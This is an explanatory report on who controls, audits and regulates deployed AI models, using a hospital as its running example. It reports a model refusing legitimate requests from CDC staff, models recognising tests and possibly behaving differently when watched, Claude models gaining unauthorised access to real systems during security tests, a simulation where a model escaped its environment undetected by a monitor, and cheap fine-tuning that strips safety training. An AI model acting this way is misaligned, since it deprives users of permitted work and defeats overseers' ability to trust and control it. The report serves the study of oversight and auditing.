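A vertically integrated company operates at several stages of a supply chain, for example by selling cloud computing, models and office software. The OECD warns that such companies can favour their own products, bundle AI with software that customers already have and make switching more expensive, even while model prices fall. It also warns that exclusive data deals could leave newcomers unable to train a competitive model. As companies give agents more access to their computer systems, security concerns could push them to buy everything from one large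 supplier.

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's record software also sells an AI model. The readmission tool would earn 80 with that model and 100 with an independent one. If the software company blocks the independent model, the project loses 20. The company could do better by allowing the independent model and charging a fee of up to 20, much as Salesforce charges for outside agents. But it might block the model anyway if it feared that the model's maker would eventually sell record software too.

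Competition authorities in several countries have studied these risks. Sofi reports that Britain's authority concluded, after a two-year investigation, that technical barriers, fees for moving data out and software licensing lock customers into their cloud providers. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) also lists reports on generative AI from the United States, the European Union, France, Canada and Portugal.

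Asoni and colleagues are less worried. They found that Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia made 88 acquisitions between 2015 and 2025, compared with 102 by all other companies in chips, computing and models. Most of the acquired companies were at a different stage of the supply chain from the buyer, usually applications. They argue that this kind of expansion can increase competition. Cloud companies that design their own chips depend less on Nvidia, and Nvidia's partnerships with new cloud companies give customers alternatives to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

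Xu and colleagues find that a merger between a model maker and the company adapting its model can help or harm customers. The merged company no longer pays a fee for the model, so it invests more in adapting it. But in their theory it also commits itself to that model, even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The merger benefits customers when experience with one model is very valuable but can hurt them when such experience matters little.

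Asoni and colleagues also argue that buyers already spread their risk. In their May 2025 survey, 80.4% of organisations that answered the question used models from more than one company or model family, and 38.4% used models from at least four. In health care, 76.2% used more than one. But only 0.5% of the people on the Harvard mailing list they used responded. Three of the researchers have also advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases, and Farronato joined an Anthropic advisory council after they collected the data.

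Companies that use several models may still do nearly all their work with one, as the Azure records showed, though the others can help them bargain. Customers have less protection elsewhere in the supply chain. Only 47.4% of the organisations that answered Asoni and colleagues' question about cloud computing used more than one provider. A hospital with accounts at four model makers will probably still keep its patients' files in one record system.

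## Who decides how a deployed system behaves and who may use it?

A hospital can get a good price for an AI model and still have little say in what it will do. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using Anthropic's general commercial model instead of Claude Gov, the version for government users. The staff knew far more about disease than Anthropic did, but they needed Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

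### From training to permissions

Training is the maker's broadest form of control because it affects every answer the model gives to every customer. Makers write down principles and train their models to follow them. OpenAI calls this document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its version a constitution. Both generally put the maker's rules above the deployer's instructions, and the deployer's instructions above the user's. A hospital that deploys a model can therefore change many of its defaults, but it can't remove the limits that only the maker may change.

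The maker's control is imperfect, since a model may behave in ways its trainers didn't intend. It is also slow, since Anthropic can't update a finished Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement.

Fine-tuning changes only one customer's copy. If the model is closed, the hospital has to use a service that the maker or host offers, and either can reject its examples or withdraw the service. But a customer can still undo much of the maker's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with most of the harmful requests they tried. If the model is open-weight, nobody can reject the examples. In 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects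 the Chinese government censors. The Brussels hospital could retrain Alibaba's model in the same way, if it knew which behaviour to look for.

The deployer's standing instructions apply to every conversation in its product. A hospital might tell its assistant never to suggest a diagnosis. The maker's training determines how reliably the model follows such instructions, and a persistent user can sometimes get it to violate them.

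The records supplied with a question determine what information the model has about the patient. The Brussels software sends at most 20 documents, and if its selection rule leaves out the note about an old allergy, no instruction will make the model mention the allergy. The model maker does not control this selection, though its model may still misread the documents it receives. People who can write in the record also have some influence over the model's output, because a model may treat text in a document as an instruction.

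Permissions limit what the system can do, however it was trained. An assistant that can read records but has no connection to the prescribing software can't prescribe. This limit doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction, though it does depend on the surrounding software being secure. The hospital shares control over permissions with the company that makes its record software, which can refuse to connect an assistant at all.

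The table shows who makes each of these decisions for a closed model the hospital rents, an open-weight model on its own server, and a model it trained from scratch.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Hospital's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training and principles | Maker | Maker | Hospital |
| Fine-tuning | Hospital, if the maker allows it | Hospital | Hospital |
| Standing instructions | Hospital, within the maker's limits | Hospital | Hospital |
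| Records supplied | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Permissions and tools | Hospital and software supplier | Hospital and software supplier | Hospital and software supplier |
| Withdrawal of the model | Maker or host | Hospital | Hospital |

A hospital has the most control over a model it trains itself, but few hospitals could train one that writes a good letter or answers an unexpected question. An open-weight model is a reasonable compromise for a hospital with the staff to run it. Models trained on medical records may also come from an organisation that isn't a hospital. Epic, for example, decides how its Cosmos-based models behave, although hospitals supplied the patient histories.

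### Usage policies, suspensions and retirements

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic can help enforce its policy for commercial Claude with software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, and Anthropic can't see those scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore calls the policy for military users "a purely contractual limit". Once Claude is running on the military's systems, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A maker can therefore keep a model's weights secret and still be unable to shut the model down. A hospital that rents a model over the internet rarely has this protection from the maker's access and control.

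Ordinary customers can lose access quickly. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a code editor, said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

When a maker retires a model, everyone using it has to switch at the same time. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because many people complained. Anthropic promises business customers at least 60 days' notice. That may be enough for Stanford, which can rerun its test questions on the replacement, but a hospital with no tests might spend most of that time writing them.

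### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the department switch suppliers.

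The government argued that a private company shouldn't be able to restrict lawful military operations. Its lawyer told an appeals court that the military feared "an operational veto" and hidden limits in the software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

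On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or use an emergency law to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

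Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations.

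The appeals judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intentions. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority considered only what Anthropic does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deceptive sabotage but not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

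In Lin's court, no one rebutted the evidence that Anthropic couldn't interfere with a deployed model. The concern about built-in restrictions is harder to dismiss. The department can look for refusals when it tests each new Claude model before using it, but it can't remove them by itself or be sure that it has found them all. The same is true of any company's closed model.

The dispute also shows how much a customer's alternatives matter. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". Some civilian agencies cut off Claude within days, while the department gave itself 180 days to remove it. By June the department had completed about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers, according to the news site MeriTalk. It would have found Anthropic's limits much harder to avoid if every maker of frontier models had insisted on them. A hospital that objected to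 a usage policy could also change suppliers, but unlike the department, it couldn't punish its former supplier.

### Release to selected users

A maker can also decide who gets its strongest model first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access, told IT Brief New Zealand that the model had found vulnerabilities that earlier models had missed. Anthropic also offered Mythos to parts of the government. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it, weeks after the president had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Having a model that few others could match probably helped Anthropic regain the government as a customer.

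Google also limited who could use Gemini 4 Carbon, which it introduced on 28 October as its strongest model (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). The model went first to a small group of cyber defenders and then gradually to other trusted partners, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Under the rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants, and those it accepts may give access only to their own security teams, must track each employee's use and can't share or resell the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a comparable partner programme.

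On 10 November, Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The restriction on access had lasted 13 days.

Makers have good reason to restrict such models, which can find security flaws for attackers as well as defenders. But restricting access also lets the maker decide whose systems get repaired first. A hospital with old software and two technicians would probably not qualify as a security partner, so it would depend on its suppliers qualifying.

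Competition limits how long a maker can withhold a model. While Google held Carbon back, most customers couldn't buy it, and rivals could sell them something else. If open models trail by about four months, a maker that withheld a model for a year would lose most of its exclusive advantage well before the year ended. Thirteen days is too short for rivals to catch up, though it may be long enough for the chosen partners to find and fix serious flaws.

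### Measuring influence by what people do

Performative power, a more direct measure of influence than sales, is how much a firm could change what people do by changing its own system. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, use this definition:

PP = sup_{a ∈ A} (1/|Q|) × Σ_{q ∈ Q} E|z_{a₀}(q) − z_a(q)|

a₀ is what the firm does now, and A is the set of other things it could do. Q is a group of people or events, such as searches, and z is the outcome of interest, such as whether someone clicks a certain link. The formula averages the change in that outcome over the group, and "sup" means it uses the alternative that would change the outcome most. Power in this sense depends on what a firm could do, even if it never does it.

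In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. That case motivated the experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, who built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of each search. More than 80 people used it for about 57,000 searches over five months. Swapping Google's first two results cut clicks on the original top result by 42%, and swapping the first and third cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the top result lost 66% of its clicks.

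These are minimum estimates of Google's power, because the extension made only a few cautious rearrangements. The sample was also small, and people who install a research tool may not search like everyone else. But the effects are large, and in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, reversing Bing's ordinary results reduced its market share by only about 3 percentage points. Together, these findings suggest that a search engine can redirect many clicks without losing many users.

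The same definition could be used to compare a model maker with a data holder. Suppose a hospital uses products from a model maker and a record-software company, and the outcome is whether a doctor orders a scan. The model maker retrains its model to recommend scans a little more readily, which changes 2% of doctors' decisions wherever they use it. The record-software company changes which documents its customers' assistants receive, which changes 10% of decisions. The hospital rewrites its own assistant's instructions, which changes 20% of its doctors' decisions.

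| Who makes the change | Decisions changed in this hospital | Share of the country's decisions within reach | Decisions changed nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 20% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Model maker | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Record-software company | 10% | 30% | 3% |

In these invented numbers, the hospital has ten times as much power as the model maker inside its own building, but the maker has 25 times as much as the hospital across the country. A data holder has strong influence over how the system behaves for its own patients and staff because it controls the instructions, the records and the permissions, but that influence doesn't extend beyond them. The software company also has wide influence, because many hospitals rely on it to select their records. A hospital could measure the real values for its own column by randomly varying the instructions or the model, much as the browser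 extension varied search results.

Profit isn't part of the definition. If competition forced the maker to sell its model at cost, the maker would still change 1% of the country's decisions. If it gave the model away, it might change more, because more hospitals would use it. Low prices show that customers can find another supplier, but they will leave over a model's behaviour only if they notice it and dislike it.

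A hospital would quickly notice if its assistant refused to discuss opioids, but it might never notice a slight preference for scans. If doctors ordered scans for 10% of 1,000 patients before the assistant was updated and 12% of another 1,000 afterwards, the difference could easily be chance. A maker that changed a default for half the country could therefore have a large total effect that no single customer could detect.

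### Many deployers, one model

A model's influence can be harmful even if nobody intends it. In an algorithmic monoculture, many organisations make decisions with the same model and so repeat its mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring system can look best to each organisation and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgments would.

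Suppose two hospitals each use a model that misses a rare disease in 10% of the patients who have it, and a patient at one hospital gets a second opinion at the other. If the models make independent mistakes, both miss the disease in 1% of cases. If the hospitals use the same model and the doctors follow it, both miss it in 10%, and the second opinion catches none of the cases the first one missed.

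Using models from different companies prevents shared mistakes less than it might seem to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A hospital that uses two frontier models may therefore get more shared mistakes than one that pairs a frontier model with a weaker model.

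Shared errors also make it harder for one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the rest, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by every firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% were. If all 20 had used the same model and ranking, three-quarters would have been. Some of this agreement is harmless, since good judges should agree that an applicant with no relevant skills is unsuitable. They also cite a theoretical argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more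 firms to choose from.

The size of the problem depends on what counts as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates can fall almost to zero when researchers choose a different baseline or a different set of models and questions. If a question has one very plausible wrong answer, two unrelated models may both choose it. Random guessing is then too low a baseline, and 60% agreement is less alarming than it looks. But whether the models share a flaw or the case is simply misleading makes no difference to a patient whose disease both hospitals miss.

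If a hospital's software leaves allergy notes out of the records it sends the assistant, the assistant may endanger every allergic patient there. A nearby hospital with different software and instructions would probably still catch the allergy. But if the flaw is in a model that both hospitals use, a patient who goes to the second one for safety may get the same bad advice.

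## Who can inspect a deployed system?

When a hospital's AI assistant misses a patient's allergy, the hospital needs to find out why. The logs show which documents the model received. If the allergy note isn't among them, the record software failed to supply it. If the note is there, someone has to test the model to find out why it missed the note and whether it will do so again. To learn how many patients the mistake has harmed, the hospital also has to check what happened to patients afterwards. Different parties often hold the model, the logs and the patients' histories, and each can usually stop outsiders from inspecting what it holds.

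### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) classifies audits by the access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can read the model's weights, record its internal activity as it answers and fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access means background information, such as training data, source code, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

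Someone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access but may know almost nothing about its training data, while a consultant who reads the maker's internal documents may know a lot about the training without having access to the weights. Neither would learn what happened to patients, since none of the four levels includes the medical records of the people a system affects.

| What the auditor needs | Who can grant it for a closed model | Who can grant it for an open-weight model on the hospital's server |
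|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | Maker, host or hospital | Nobody's permission needed |
| Weights and internal activity | Maker | Nobody's permission needed |
| Training data and records | Maker | Maker |
| The assistant's instructions and logs | Hospital (maker or host may keep some logs) | Hospital |
| What happened to patients | Hospital | Hospital |

An auditor who tests a rented model directly is also testing a different system from the hospital's assistant, which adds its own instructions and records to every question.

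### The limits of test questions

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence of how the system would behave in practice. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model and carry less risk of leaking the maker's secrets.

However, an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions. Suppose the auditor draws n questions at random from those that real users ask, and the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures at all is

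(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 10,000 good answers in a row, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. An assistant that answers a million questions a year could still fail 300 times. The calculation also assumes ordinary users, whereas someone who wants to misuse the model will look for the questions that make it fail.

White-box access gives an auditor better ways to look for a model's flaws. The auditor can calculate how each small change to a question would affect the answer, and use those calculations to find an input that makes the model fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. Fine-tuning can also restore abilities that safety training only suppressed, as ten harmful examples did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

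Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor's only evidence against pandering is conversations in which the model doesn't do it. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a collection of conversations, but Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect, and a poor classifier could miss information that is there.

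Developers worry that auditors could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or bringing auditors into a secure room at the company. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. But they expect developers to limit access unless the law requires it. When they wrote, outside audits of the leading closed models had been almost entirely black-box, as far as the public knew.

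### METR's reviews of Anthropic

By 2026 some makers were letting auditors see much more. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that these companies use internally and that customers could not test.

In an August risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their maker didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate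 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

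On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, but it can redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other AI developers.

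METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Competition between labs makes this worse, because evidence that a lab is pulling ahead is what its rivals most want to see.

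Access also depends on the maker's goodwill. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it hadn't first given the model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. AISI did get a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

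Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for auditors who work inside the company. A model can do damage there long before its release, and the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo tests models for dangerous behaviour and wants to become such an auditor itself, but its argument explains why even white-box access to a finished model can come too late.

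### Models that suspect a test

Apollo's other reason is that models can recognise tests. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases, but never when it considers that it might be in a test. If it considers this in 96% of test runs, then 1,000 test runs will contain about four cases of misbehaviour instead of 100. A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently, but an auditor who reads only its answers can't easily tell whether its behaviour has changed.

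Anthropic's researchers have tried to measure this by reviewing transcripts of its safety tests with tools that interpret a model's internal activity. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of the Opus 5.5 transcripts, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't report how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The 43% can't be compared directly with AISI's 96%, because the tests were different and considering a possibility is a much lower bar than acting on it.

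An auditor with white-box access could weaken a model's internal signal that seems to represent being tested, then repeat the test. If the model behaved worse, its earlier good behaviour would have been partly a response to being watched. Customers can't do this with a closed model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

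### Searching the logs

Records of what a system did avoid some of these problems, but only if someone finds the relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems in three incidents during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

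That search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in August, in another set of transcripts they came across while gathering material for METR. Preparing for an outside audit had exposed a gap in the company's own investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This second search found no other incident as serious, but using Claude to check Claude carries a risk, since models from the same company tend to share mistakes.

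These were logs of Anthropic's own tests. When a hospital uses a model, the hospital has the best logs, because it can see the instructions, the records its software selected and what the doctor did next. The model's maker or host may keep some of the conversations, but it would struggle to spot a missed allergy if the allergy note never reached the model.

Logs may also become less useful as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one simulation, models tried to get out of a weakly protected computing environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. Of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made, 45% succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The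 model refused to try in 64% of runs, and it was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Still, the result suggests that a hospital shouldn't assume a log of an agent's actions will reveal everything that matters.

### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that continually estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 76% to 83%, where guessing gives 50%.

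In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the records of about 38,000 hospital stays. They measured an AUROC of 63%. At the alert level they tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. They could find this out without Epic's training data because they had the scores and the patients' records, as did any hospital that used the model.

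*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests at other hospitals with results ranging from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

Part of the explanation was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Such a model can look accurate while flagging cases that doctors have already spotted. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed this and other problems with the method. The new version also replaced the original formula with a set of decision trees and let each hospital fine-tune the model on its own patients.

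*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Epic had told the researchers in a video meeting that its own tests gave an AUROC of 83% to 86%. This time the company's figures held up fairly well, and the new version beat the old one at every site.

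| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Alert score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital still can't rely on results from elsewhere. If Michigan had used Emory's alert score of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Even at a score of 14, about 188 of every 1,000 Michigan patients would trigger an alert, and only about 25 of those 188 would have sepsis. The researchers also left out almost a third of Michigan's sepsis cases (last row) because those patients developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, and Epic says the model is unreliable under those conditions.

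The hospitals' records also let Wong and colleagues check for bias. They found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the groups' different rates of sepsis would explain. Each hospital ran the analysis itself and shared only the results, so none had to hand over its patients' files.

But hospital records aren't a perfect guide to what happened to patients. The study counted sepsis only if a doctor had ordered tests for infection and given antibiotics, so it missed any case that nobody treated. It also wasn't designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

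A model can stay in use after a published study finds that it performs poorly. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version of the model.

### What open weights leave out

Anyone with the right hardware has white-box access to an open-weight model. Researchers can search it for hidden abilities and publish their methods, and others can repeat the tests on the same file years later, when a closed model may be unavailable. Research on open models can also reveal weaknesses in closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from methods researchers developed on open models.

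Training data is much harder to examine. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included a full account of what went into the training data and how the developer prepared it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, asks for such an account. Without it, an auditor may not be able to tell whether a model was trained on the questions in a medical exam, or whether someone planted text in the training data to make the model misbehave. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used public training sets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

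Developers could disclose more. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's training data and code along with the weights. Companies have commercial and legal reasons not to do the same, since the data may be their main advantage or may include work they didn't have permission to use.

Open weights also leave no central log. The Brussels hospital can keep a complete record of how its doctors use Alibaba's model, but Alibaba sees none of it. This protects patients' privacy. But if 100 hospitals each saw the same strange error once, each might dismiss it as a fluke, and nobody would see all 100 errors together. An auditor also has to check which version a hospital is running, because a deployer can change the weights, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, and a clean result for the published weights doesn't cover an altered copy.

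### Dangerous abilities and harm in use

To find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, an auditor needs access to the model, preferably with its safeguards off and with permission to fine-tune it. The auditor can't learn this from proprietary data such as a hospital's archive. If the model is closed, only its maker can grant the necessary access, so even a government institute depends on the maker's cooperation unless a law requires the maker to cooperate.

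The hospital's records matter much more for finding out whether an assistant harms patients or serves some groups worse than others. An auditor can learn something from the model alone, for example by sending it two invented cases that differ only in the patient's race. But this won't show whether doctors follow any worse advice the model gives, or whether the hospital's records for one group are so incomplete that the assistant misses more of those patients' allergies.

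A model's developer can block an audit by refusing access far more effectively than a hospital can. Hundreds of hospitals had the scores and records needed to test Epic's first sepsis model, and a test at just one of them showed that it could perform badly. If Anthropic refuses to let auditors examine Claude's weights, they can't get those weights from another company. They could study an open model instead, but it might lack the newest abilities, which often most need testing.

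Hospitals lose this advantage when a harm is rare. If an assistant causes a serious injury once in 100,000 answers, a hospital that uses it 20,000 times a year will see one case every five years, on average. Five hundred such hospitals would see about 100 cases a year, but someone would have to combine their records to notice the pattern. Epic might be able to do this with its Cosmos database, but it also builds prediction models from those records, so the company best placed to find rare harms from those models would be checking its own product.

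## What can governments require of model makers and data holders?

A government that wants to stop an AI assistant from harming patients can put legal duties on the model maker, the hospital or the company that makes the hospital's record software. So far, lawmakers have written most new AI rules for model makers, which they identify mainly by how much computing power the makers use. The rules for data holders come mostly from competition, privacy and health law.

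### Makers and deployers under the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of new general-purpose models to document how they built and tested each model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its maker must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A maker can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

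A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Epic's largest Comet model | 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10²² |

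By this estimate, training the model in the Brussels hospital took about half the computing that triggers the presumption. The official count can include other work, such as generating synthetic training data, so Alibaba's total may be higher. Outside estimates put GPT-4, a 2023 model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold, while some stronger, more efficient models are below it.

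Comet probably wouldn't count as a general-purpose model. The Commission's rough test is 10²³ operations and the ability to produce text, speech, images or video, but Comet produces sequences of medical events. Rules for medical devices might still apply to it. A threshold based on computing doesn't measure the power that comes from holding 118 million patient histories.

Alibaba also has lighter duties because it publishes Qwen3-235B under a free licence. Unless the model poses systemic risk, Alibaba must produce only a copyright policy and a training summary. It has until August 2027 to do so because it released the model before the rules began.

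A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the maker's duties if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, but those duties cover only the modification. For Qwen3-235B, that would mean training on about 12 trillion more tokens. The whole training set for NYU Langone's Lang1 models is 707 billion tokens, or 6% of that. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its records will therefore almost never legally become a model maker, and neither will someone who removes a model's safeguards, because that takes very little training.

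Under the EU AI Act, a deployer's duties depend on how it uses AI. For a high-risk use, a hospital must assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and ensure that the data it supplies is relevant and representative. The hospital could breach that last duty if its software leaves out allergy notes. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so a hospital that repurposes a general assistant to prioritize emergency patients also takes on the duties of the system's provider, including risk management and technical documentation.

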